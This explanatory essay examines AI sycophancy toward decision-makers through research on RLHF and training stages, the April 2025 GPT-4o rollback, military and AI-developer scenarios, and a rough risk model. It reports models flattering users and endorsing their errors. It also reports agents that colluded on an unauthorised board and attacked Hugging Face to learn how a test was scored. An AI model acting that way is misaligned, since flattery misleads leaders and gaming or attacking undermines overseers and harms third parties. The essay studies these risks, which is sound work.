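# AI Sycophancy Toward Decision-Makers as a Route to Catastrophic Error

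## What sycophancy is and why it needs no hidden goal

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to fit an answer to the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers have measured it since at least 2022, mostly with trivia questions, opinion surveys and requests for personal advice. A chatbot that overpraises a poem does little harm, but the same tendency may matter more when the user commands an army, runs a bank or sits in a cabinet.

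In a hypothetical case, a defence minister wants to move two brigades up to a disputed border because she expects the neighbouring state to back down and return to talks. She gives a language model the plan and her reasons, and asks for an assessment. The model calls the plan firm but measured, puts its steps in a clearer order, lists some risks with a remedy for each, and offers to draft the cabinet paper. Its reply contains no false statements, but it doesn't address what happens if the neighbour does not back down, even though the plan depends on it doing so. Nobody built the model to start a war, and it has no stake in the border. If a sceptical colleague had entered the same facts and called the move reckless, the model would have agreed with him just as fluently.

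### What counts as sycophancy

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that "sycophancy" historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human agent with a motive. The word fits software awkwardly because researchers can observe only a language model's behaviour, and different researchers use it for different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for political views the user already holds, and failure to question how a request for advice frames the situation.

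These measures differ on whether sycophancy requires a factual error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a false belief, which simplifies the mathematics. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) drops that requirement and counts a response as sycophantic if affirming the user displaces independent judgement or a correction that was due. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not qualify on their own. The minister's case needs the wider definition because there is no known correct answer to check her plan against when she submits it.

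For open-ended cases like these, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the idea of social sycophancy, defined as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the image of themselves that people try to maintain in company. The definition is broad enough to include agreement with a user's factual errors, but "social sycophancy" below refers only to what the paper adds to earlier work, which is affirmation of the user's actions, plans or self-image, where there may be no fact to check. The paper's benchmark scores four behaviours: validating the user's feelings and perspective, hedging where clear guidance is due, adopting the user's framing without question, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on. The researchers ran it on 11 models between March and September 2025. On requests for advice, the models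 validated the user 72% of the time, against 22% for human respondents, and accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, against 60%.

Human answers are a convenient basis for comparison but not necessarily correct, so the team added a test that does not depend on them. They gave each model both sides of the same quarrel. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of pairs. GPT-4o wrote the second version of each story, and the rewriting may account for some of the inconsistency. But an unusual moral outlook would not easily explain a rate that high, because a model that applied one consistently would side with one party.

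Hallucination differs from sycophancy because a model that hallucinates produces false content regardless of what the user believes. Shapira and colleagues exclude such "competency failures" from their measure. The usual experiment also excludes them, because researchers ask a question plainly, ask it again with the user's opinion attached, and measure how the answers change. Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The minister would need some of it for the endorsement to do damage. Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and crediting evidence for what one already believes, would make the minister more likely to accept the endorsement. Both biases can occur even when the model doesn't flatter anyone. Scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives its overseers to pursue its own objective, is harder to distinguish from sycophancy because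 a scheming model might also flatter.

### How training can produce it

A language model begins as a predictor of text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers become a score that the model learns to raise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard mathematics. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by assigning each answer a score r. The most common assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley-Terry model, is

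P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 0.5 means that people choose answer a about 62% of the time.

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. A parameter, beta, sets the weight of the penalty. The ideal solution to this problem has an exact form:

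tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / beta)

Each answer's original probability is its starting weight, which rises or falls according to the answer's score. When beta is small, the penalty is light and high-scoring answers are strongly favoured.

Suppose the minister's question has only two possible answers, a wrong endorsement and a correct objection. Before tuning, the model endorses 20% of the time, so the odds of an endorsement are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Raters slightly prefer endorsements, by 62% to 38%, and the reward model assigns endorsements an advantage of 0.5. With beta at 0.25, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0.5 / 0.25) = exp(2), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85, a probability of about 65%, so the raters' slight preference has turned the minority answer into the usual one. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other values.

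| Starting share of the wrong, agreeable answer | Its reward advantage | Beta | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7% |
| 20% | −0.5 | 0.25 | 3% |

The last two rows are examples of general results that Shapira and colleagues prove. Tuning has little effect when the original model is already nearly certain of its answer, and it suppresses sycophancy when the reward favours correction. Agreement with the user's error grows exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r / beta) than correcting ones. Under strong tuning, the highest scores dominate this average, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase agreement with the error even if correcting answers generally score higher.

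This can happen even if raters don't want flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expect of AI, but cautions that what people say they want may differ from what they prefer in use. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find the agreeing answer more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. The second possibility leads them to conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. On their account, the bias has no political direction and can favour the view of whoever is asking, hawk or dove.

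To measure how often real reward models favour sycophantic replies, researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies endorsing the error and 64 correcting it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of candidates made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on prompts where the corrections scored higher. RLHF therefore doesn't inherently make models more or less sycophantic, and on most of these prompts the reward favoured the truth. But these questions had known answers, and a reward model has less evidence to judge by when it scores advice about a border.

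### Where in training the tendency arises

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models with questions in which the user first introduces himself as holding some view on politics, philosophy or research into language processing. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, that work found that large models agreed with the stated opinion before any RLHF, and that RLHF neither added to the habit nor removed it. A rerun of part of the test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 found little or no agreement of this kind until later, instruction-tuned versions. (A base model is one that has learned only to predict text.)

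In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants then in use, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, on more open-ended tasks. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked. A tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to non-existent mistakes on 98% of questions. The researchers acknowledged that how far an assistant should shift towards its user's view is a nuanced question. A minister who has read the intelligence file knows things that a model does not, so her opinion is some evidence, but "Are you sure?" with no reason given is almost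 no evidence.

The same team then looked for the cause in the preference data, labelling 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features and fitting a statistical model to people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness helped too, and no single feature shifted the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points. The team also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers had an advantage because the researchers had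 picked each one as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Some kinds of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning against that preference model, while using it to select among candidate answers reduced others. A good deal of sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Preference data also don't fully explain social sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers in several datasets were slightly more validating and more indirect than rejected ones (38% against 33% for validation in advice queries), but no more likely to accept the user's framing. The minister's problem is a model that accepts the framing it is given, and these data give no sign that raters caused that behavior.

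In an October 2026 paper, Yao and colleagues compared open models at different stages of training. They tested 13 versions from five families, covering the base model, fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and the released product. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim that a particular option was right. For each question, they measured the model's lead, meaning how strongly it favoured its own answer over the suggested one, and the push, meaning how much of that lead the claim removed. An answer flips only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Earlier studies had mostly counted flips, which does not distinguish a model that resists suggestion from one that started out more certain.

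Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and the size of the shift depended on who made the claim. A professor had more effect than a stranger with a record of errors, and a user who insisted had more effect than the professor. Ten such comparisons came out the same way before and after later training in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the shift came from something simpler than deference, since a sentence that only mentioned an option, without endorsing it, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Later training made the models about two to twenty times firmer in their leading answers, so they switched less often, but it did not reduce the weight they gave the claim.

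Giving way in conversation had a different origin, which was the training that follows the base model. When the user answered a correct reply with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answer. Every version trained further gave up correct answers more often than its own base did, even when the two were equally certain. When the user named an alternative instead, the further-trained versions adopted it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right, against 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. For most of these versions, being more certain of an answer did little or nothing to prevent this. One released model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, was much better at keeping the answers it was most certain of, so the training recipe makes a difference.

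This complicates the explanation that raters teach models to flatter. One family of models gave way most after fine-tuning on examples, before any preference tuning, and preference tuning then reduced the habit. In another family, the habit grew at every stage. The formula above describes a real way for sycophancy to grow, but it cannot be the only source. The study is narrow. Its main models have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and its conversations last two turns. It scores only a single-letter answer, so it leaves out models that reason before they answer and open questions such as the minister's.

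### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case outside the laboratory. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

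OpenAI's explanation matches the mechanism described above quite closely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example, this corresponds to a larger reward advantage for the agreeable answer. The thumbs ratings also come from the person who asked the question, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most bias. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed remains unknown.

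Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company released the model because those users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. It conceded in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). User approval had thus served both as part of the training signal and as evidence that the training had worked.

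### Whether approval is itself a goal

Calling harm from sycophancy goal-free means that it can arise without the model pursuing any hidden objective across situations. A model might also have such objectives, but the minister's endorsement does not require them.

One can object that wanting approval is itself a goal. Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and seeking something implies having a goal. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". *How likely is deceptive alignment?* also describes sycophants as having a goal. It compares AI systems to candidates for running one's business: saints, who really want to help; sycophants, who want to make the owner happy and the business look healthy;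 and schemers, who want control for their own purposes.

Whether a sycophantic model has a goal depends largely on what "goal" means. In a weak sense, anything that reliably tends towards a result has that result as its goal, so a model tuned on approval has approval as its goal. Adler's remark is true in this sense: training had produced behaviour at odds with the company's published specification. Writers on scheming worry about goals in a stronger sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes systems that plan towards internally represented goals of broad scope, which could lead them to seek power once in use. In *New report*, a summary of his study of scheming, Joe Carlsmith grants that careless feedback will reward many kinds of faked good behaviour, but he reserves the word "schemer" for a system that fakes it as part of a strategy for gaining power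 later.

A trained disposition to agree can produce sycophancy within a single conversation. The model leans towards the user's view and has no aim left to pursue when the conversation ends. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory feature worsens sycophancy in some cases. Memory gives the model more of the user's views, and the same disposition acts on this longer input. An objective pursued across many conversations would produce different behaviour. A model with the goal of having the brigades at the border would encourage the minister and try to persuade her sceptical colleague. Cheng and colleagues found models siding with both parties to a quarrel, which would not advance any goal about how the quarrel should end.

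That result does not rule out a general goal of winning approval, since a model with that goal would also please both parties. Evidence for such a goal would be the model seeking approval in other ways, such as coaxing users into leaving good ratings or hiding an error from one user to protect its scores in later conversations. None of the experiments described here tested for this behavior. The tuning formula cannot settle the question either, because it gives the probabilities of answers but not how the network computes them.

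Two findings suggest that sycophancy doesn't require a drive to please. First, the base models that Yao and colleagues tested had never been through preference tuning, yet they already moved towards claims in the prompt. That part of the behaviour came from predicting text, in which an assertion that the answer is B tends to precede the answer B. Second, *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three hypothesised modes of sycophancy in 948 situations of social pressure. The modes produced nearly indistinguishable text, but the network's internal states separated them perfectly from the 14th layer onward, and they relied on different circuitry. This is only weak evidence against a single drive to please, since internal states can differ because the situations differ, whatever the motive.

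If a model did plan for approval, it would not be "goal-free", but it would still not be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense unless the approval served some later bid for power. A schemer has reason to behave well when it suspects a test. A model that is only disposed to agree has no such reason, so testing for sycophancy should reveal it. OpenAI had not arranged to test for it before its launch. A developer could also establish that a model has no hidden objectives without learning whether it will endorse the minister's plan. The minister cannot tell from the endorsement which kind of model wrote it. She could resubmit the plan as a rival's proposal that she dislikes and see whether the assessment changes.

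## The case that agreement alone could lead to catastrophe

An endorsement causes harm only when someone acts on it. People who think sycophancy could help cause a catastrophe describe a sequence that doesn't require the model to have goals of its own. A leader reveals the plan she prefers, and the model endorses a flaw in it. She grows more confident, or stops looking for dissent. She then does something that is hard to reverse, and the harm is very large.

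Most of the people who make this case write about armed forces, and some write about the companies that build AI. Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval commander, writes in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* that "AI does not challenge the commander's preconceptions. It validates them". The paper appeared in the journal of India's United Service Institution. He and the others offer arguments, warnings and hypothetical examples, but none of them measured how often an agreeable model changes what a leader does.

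### How an endorsement could lead to disaster

A leader can hardly ask for useful help without showing what she wants. The defence minister gave the model her reasons along with her plan. Even if she had asked for a neutral comparison of three options, she might have described her favourite at greater length. In a military headquarters, the request itself can reveal the preference, since an officer who asks for strike options has probably already decided against waiting.

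The model's agreement is then hard to recognise as an error. The minister's plan depends on a guess about how the neighbouring state will behave, and her own confidence is one of the few pieces of evidence about this in the prompt. The first official to read the cabinet paper would probably catch a wrong date, but might not question the assumption that the neighbour will back down, particularly once the model has made the paper look carefully reviewed by putting the steps in order and attaching a remedy to every listed risk.

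The minister may then become more confident. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites Princeton researchers who found that a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. She could also go wrong without becoming more confident. With a finished draft and little time, she might not call her sceptical colleague, or she might call him only after the paper has gone round, when he has to argue against a polished document. Srivatsan describes a similar imbalance among commanders under pressure: "Deviation requires justification; alignment requires none."

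The minister's mistake is harder to correct than most mistakes caused by everyday sycophancy. A programmer who gets flattering advice about bad code finds out when the code fails, and can fix it. The minister also finds out, but by then the neighbour may have mobilised, and withdrawing the brigades would no longer restore the earlier position. Her reasoning may be no worse than the programmer's, but her mistake does more harm because she commands an army and learns of the problem too late.

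Any one disaster of this kind is unlikely because every step has to happen. One reply is that the steps tend to occur together. A crisis leaves leaders less time to consult sceptics and also pushes them towards acts they cannot take back.

### What military writers expect to go wrong

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) argues that sycophancy aggravates military users' existing cognitive biases in the short term and makes the whole organisation trust the system too much in the long term. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, presents both effects as theory and offers the paper as an initial perspective on the subject.

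In an interview for Stories of Purpose The Hague's *AI in the battlefield*, Kwik imagines an officer who hopes to hear that a target is clear of civilians. He gets that answer from his AI assistant, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. An officer with a strong confirmation bias might have played down a report about the family anyway. But with this assistant the officer never receives the report, so even one who was willing to change his mind would have no reason to do so.

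A policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy helps show where such an error could enter a real procedure. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways discuss software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets and ranks courses of action for commanders. They point out that although a person formally authorises the use of force, the system has already framed the choice by then. Sycophancy is one of the many possible failures they list, and their example is a system that plays down its estimate of civilian harm because an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

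Elsewhere in the memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the software in normal use. An analyst asks for new strike options because a target is about to move. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways don't put their two examples together, but the combination is worrying because, if the estimate is too low, all three people checking the decision rely on the same wrong number.

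They classify sycophancy as a kind of misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives its operators did not intend. This fits the weak sense of "goal" described earlier. They list automation bias and confirmation bias separately, as weaknesses of people and institutions. They also say that researchers have observed the technical failures on their list in experiments, and they judge that these failures could plausibly affect military operations. The list also includes a bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises, which is a different danger. A model that recommends escalation to hawks and doves alike is not sycophantic, although it would also fail to correct a hawk.

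Kwik's long-term effect, overtrust, is harder to illustrate. It could plausibly develop when an assistant keeps agreeing with judgements that officers consider sound, because they may conclude that the assistant has sound judgement too. Their trust then rests on their own opinions, and they may extend it to questions on which they have no opinion. Kwik doubts that designers can ever remove sycophancy completely.

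Srivatsan describes a related process in which the system agrees with an institution's doctrine as well as with one commander. Planners build assumptions into the system, such as that an adversary will act rationally, and historical data that reflect the same assumptions then seem to confirm them. The system can still generate unlikely and dangerous scenarios, but they get low confidence scores and end up in an annex. Commanders under pressure accept whatever fits the doctrine, and each acceptance strengthens the original assumptions, until the scenarios that don't fit never reach the person who decides.

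In this account, sycophancy makes an existing problem worse. If a commander favours strikes over diplomacy, the system ranks targets to suit him and never raises the diplomatic alternatives. In Srivatsan's most extreme example, Pakistan authorises the use of tactical nuclear weapons under severe conventional pressure. A system that had learned from 25 years of nuclear restraint would put the chance of this below 1% and leave the contingency in an annex. Officers who raised the possibility would have no procedure for making sure the commander saw it.

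Much of this could happen without sycophancy. A system that had learned from the same history would give a dove the same low figure as a hawk. To show that sycophancy contributes, researchers would have to change only the commander's stated preference and see whether the ranking changes. The low figure may also be correct. A chance of slightly under 1% that an enemy will use nuclear weapons is a good reason to prepare, but a ranking by likelihood alone hides that reason because it ignores the size of the harm. Srivatsan claims that the 2026 Iran war confirms his hypothesis, but this is his own reading of events.

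*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar warning published on 9 June 2026 in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. The article called sycophancy a "severe threat" at a time when the military was relying more on automated systems. It said training methods and user feedback lead models to endorse blatant errors to suit the person asking. In command, intelligence and wargaming, it argued, such models would distort assessments and ignore alternatives, which would reinforce prejudices and validate choices commanders had already made. It expected this to cause more tactical and strategic miscalculation, more losses and more collateral damage.

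The warning appeared in PLA Daily, which belongs to the Central Military Commission, the body at the top of China's armed forces. Lim (2026) notes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional authorisation. The article is therefore good evidence of what the institution is willing to say in public, but it does not show what officers privately believe or that a sycophantic system has caused an accident. It also supports a position the newspaper already held. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that gave the human commander final authority over operations using AI.

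Lim argues that Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers give their subordinates a reason to report whatever Xi wants to hear. Software that draws on readiness reports and personnel records would absorb these distortions, while software that relies mainly on sensors would be much less exposed. A model using the distorted data would give the same answer whoever asked, so this is not sycophancy as defined here. But even an entirely candid model could give a leader flattering advice by passing on the flattery in its data. A sycophantic model would add its own agreement to reports that officers had already shaped to please the leader.

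### When the decision-makers are AI developers

John Wentworth, who works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that the same sequence could take place inside an AI company. He criticizes research on "control", which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are scheming. He thinks scheming by the first very capable systems accounts for only a small part of the danger, and that developers are more likely to be misled by bad work that no system intended to be bad.

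He starts with a deliberately simplified picture in which AI development has two important stages. In the first, a system of roughly human ability speeds up research. In the second, developers build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved certain technical problems. The developers hope the first system will solve those problems, but it gives them "slop", work that looks fine at first glance. They believe the problems are solved, go ahead, and discover the mistake too late or not at all. They cannot test the solution safely, because the decisive test is to build the superintelligence.

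In one version of this story, the early system is sycophantic. It produces clever arguments that the alignment team's favourite ideas will work, the team believes them, and the ideas fail. Like the minister, the team has a preferred plan, an adviser that supports it, and a decision that nobody can undo. Wentworth adds that someone might examine the system and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, but the solution would still be wrong.

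The team could ask the system to attack its own proposal or to prove that it works. Wentworth expects this to fail too, because a search will usually find arguments that satisfy these particular researchers before it finds a real solution. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate solution in 1,000 is correct and one in 50 is wrong but convincing enough to pass review. If the team always recognises a correct solution and adopts the first candidate that passes, it will adopt a wrong one about 95% of the time. Even if reviewers catch nine out of ten of the convincing errors, the team will still adopt a wrong solution 67% of the time. Catching 99 out of 100 lowers this to 17%.

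An AI system could produce excellent proofs but poor alignment research, so impressive results in other fields would not show that its alignment research is good. Developers can train a system effectively where they can check its answers, as in much of mathematics and programming. Where they cannot, training rewards whatever the evaluators find persuasive, including answers that exploit their blind spots.

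Wentworth gives no probability for the sycophantic version. He lists it beside others that have little to do with flattery, such as a company that never asks its alignment team, or one that carries out a simplified plan because large organisations are hard to steer. He accepts 2 to 20% as a sensible range for the chance that an early system schemes successfully, but thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, replied that Wentworth's argument was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research. The two disagree about how likely scheming is and how easily developers could fix it, and have not debated this at length.

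Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, finds Wentworth's route to disaster plausible. He concludes that safety researchers should consider helping to make AI models reason better, and sharing what they learn with the leading companies, even though this would probably also speed up AI development. He wants models that follow an argument where it leads and recognise the limits of what they know. When he asked models for new proofs in early 2025, they instead gave plausible-looking answers that assumed what they were meant to prove, and the errors in newer models' proofs took him longer to find. This is one researcher's experience, and the models he used are now old.

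One objection to Demski is that a model which produces only convincing nonsense is a weak model. It should be as bad at building a superintelligence as at making one safe, so the disaster would never happen. Demski answers that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a system in the short term and discard the changes that don't. Long-term effects take much longer to appear, so bad advice about them doesn't get filtered out in the same way.

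Demski has more difficulty with the objection that some developers will go ahead whatever answers their models give. People can convince themselves that they have solved a hard problem without a machine's help. He grants that his position depends partly on an AI system's "I don't know" being much better than a convincing wrong answer. If the leading companies would ignore that answer, he agrees that sharing almost anything that could speed up their work is a bad idea. The model's flattery would not change the outcome in that case either.

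### A simple estimate of the added risk

A rough estimate of the danger multiplies four quantities:

added catastrophes per year = decisions per year × share with a badly flawed plan × added chance of proceeding × chance of catastrophe

The first term counts major decisions on which leaders consult a model. The third is the increase in the chance that a flawed plan goes ahead because of the model's advice, and the last is the chance that such a plan, once under way, ends in catastrophe. With invented figures,

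200 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02

If 20 of 200 decisions each year involve a badly flawed plan, and the model's advice raises the chance of proceeding with each by five percentage points, one extra flawed plan goes ahead each year on average. If one in 50 such plans ends in catastrophe, the advice adds 0.02 catastrophes a year, or one every 50 years on average. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance of at least one added catastrophe in a decade would be about 18%. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast.

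The third term is the counterfactual effect, or how much the advice changes what leaders do. Suppose leaders consider 20 badly flawed plans a year and would proceed with 60% of them on their own and 65% with the model. Then 13 go ahead with the model, which may have endorsed all of them. Blaming the model for all 13 would put its contribution at 0.26 catastrophes a year. But 12 of those plans, accounting for 0.24 catastrophes, would have gone ahead anyway, so the model adds only 0.02. An investigator who found a flattering transcript after a failed operation could not tell from it whether the operation would have gone ahead without the model.

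The answer also depends on whom the model has replaced. If the minister would otherwise have consulted a frank analyst, who would have cut the chance of proceeding to 45%, the model has added 20 percentage points. If she would have consulted an aide who agrees with everything, it may have added nothing. Even a sycophantic model can reduce the risk, since the dangers it lists alongside a plan may include one she had missed.

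The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others at their original values. The ranges are as invented as the figures.

| Term changed | Low value | High value | Added catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 100 | 400 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Share with a badly flawed plan | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Added chance of proceeding | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.008 to 0.08 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.05 |

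The added chance of proceeding is the most important uncertainty in the estimate because it could be zero or negative, in which case the model would add no risk, however large the other terms are. Leaders certainly make major decisions, some of their plans are badly flawed, and some flawed plans end in disaster, so those three terms must be above zero. Someone could reasonably choose a much wider range for the chance of catastrophe, which would make the estimate much larger or smaller.

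Evidence on that term is mixed. The Princeton finding about confidence contrasts with an experiment whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Researchers built a replica of a military targeting system, tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, and found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm's advice, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. This counts against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a machine recommends. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because a person who distrusts a machine's suggestions may still welcome its support for her own. Armed forces may not be collecting the data that would help. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect the people who use them.

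The same formula applies to the AI developers, with very different values. There may be only one decision to build a superintelligence. If the safety plan has a 0.5 chance of being badly flawed, the model's flattery adds 0.05 to the chance of proceeding, and a flawed plan has a 0.5 chance of leading to catastrophe, the added risk is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or slightly over 1%. These figures are also invented, but under them this one decision carries as much risk as 125 of the ordinary decisions in the first example.

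The formula leaves out some of the harm agreement could do. It counts only plans that go ahead, but a model can just as readily agree with a leader who wants to ignore a warning. It also treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed. In the border dispute, the neighbouring state's defence minister may be consulting a similar model, which tells him that standing firm is the measured response. Models often did the same in the personal quarrels that Cheng and colleagues gave them. If both ministers become more certain that the other will back down, a flawed plan on either side is more likely to end in war.

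## The case that it would remain an ordinary, correctable error

People who doubt that sycophancy could end in catastrophe mostly accept that models flatter their users. Some expect somebody to notice the resulting errors before they do much harm, and some expect developers to fix the fault as it shows up. Others point out that leaders have always had flatterers, so one more may change very little. All three are reasons to think that the added chance of proceeding with a flawed plan, the most uncertain term in the estimate above, is close to zero or soon will be.

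### Whether a catastrophe needs an adversary

Routine checks work well against faults that are no more likely to occur where inspectors forget to look, such as cracks in an engine part. The hijackers of September 2001, by contrast, exploited security procedures that assumed hijackers wanted to land and negotiate. On this view, an AI system could cause a catastrophe only if, like the hijackers, it pursued a goal and searched for gaps in human checks. A system that merely flatters people makes mistakes that the many people who review a major decision can catch before it takes effect.

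A more detailed version of the argument is that training will produce deceitful, sycophantic and lazy systems. Suppose a researcher breeds mice to solve mazes but can measure only how quickly the cheese disappears. A mouse that squeezes through a gap in the wall beats one that has learned the route. The researcher blocks that gap, and the next winners use another. After many generations the mice are very fast but know little about mazes. AI companies also judge their systems by results they can only partly check, and they pay for computing, so they favour whatever looks impressive at low cost.

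Like an office slacker who plays politics to keep his job, a system shaped in this way would have little use for a plan to conquer the world, which would be difficult, dangerous and expensive. It would also be bad at helping people cause harm. Terrorists who asked it for a biological weapon would get something that looked brilliant but barely worked, and their failed attack would put everyone else on guard.

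This is a fairly good argument against some routes to human extinction, but it is much weaker in the defence minister's case. The terrorists need a competent model because they have no weapon, but the minister already has brigades, and bad advice is enough for her to misuse them. The fullest statement of the argument includes a similar concession, that lazy, flattering systems in key government posts could cause a catastrophe while every official measure showed improvement.

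The prediction that AI systems will be lazy also looks weaker than it once did. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a hacking test to a large number of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) that were meant to work separately. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them shared messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. They worked hard to get around a check when only a test result was at stake, so an AI system can search for gaps in human checks without aiming to take power.

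Sycophancy doesn't involve a search of that kind, but its errors aren't random either, because training selects for answers that satisfy the reader. Here the reader is the minister, who is also the first to check the answer. Suppose 100 different wrong assessments of her plan are equally likely, and she would spot the mistake in 90 of them. If the model erred at random, she would miss 10% of its errors. Now suppose training has multiplied the weight of each answer she would accept by 7.4, the factor in the earlier worked example. The ten wrong assessments she would accept then have a combined weight of 74 out of 164, so she would miss 45% of the model's errors. With the lightest penalty in the earlier table, the factor is about 148 and she would miss 94%.

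The example assumes that training favours the errors this particular minister would miss. But the model was trained on ratings from other people, whose blind spots may differ from hers. Training can still give a model a general tendency to fit its answers to the views in the prompt, and her prompt contains her views.

The sceptics still have a point about other checkers, because the model has fitted its answer to the minister and not to the colleague who doubts her plan. If he spots 90% of the mistakes she misses, the share that gets past both falls from 45% to 4.5%. A scheming model would have a reason to deceive him as well. Independent review should therefore work better against sycophancy than against scheming, provided that the colleague sees the plan in time and doesn't defer to the minister.

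### Whether developers can patch it as engineers patch aircraft

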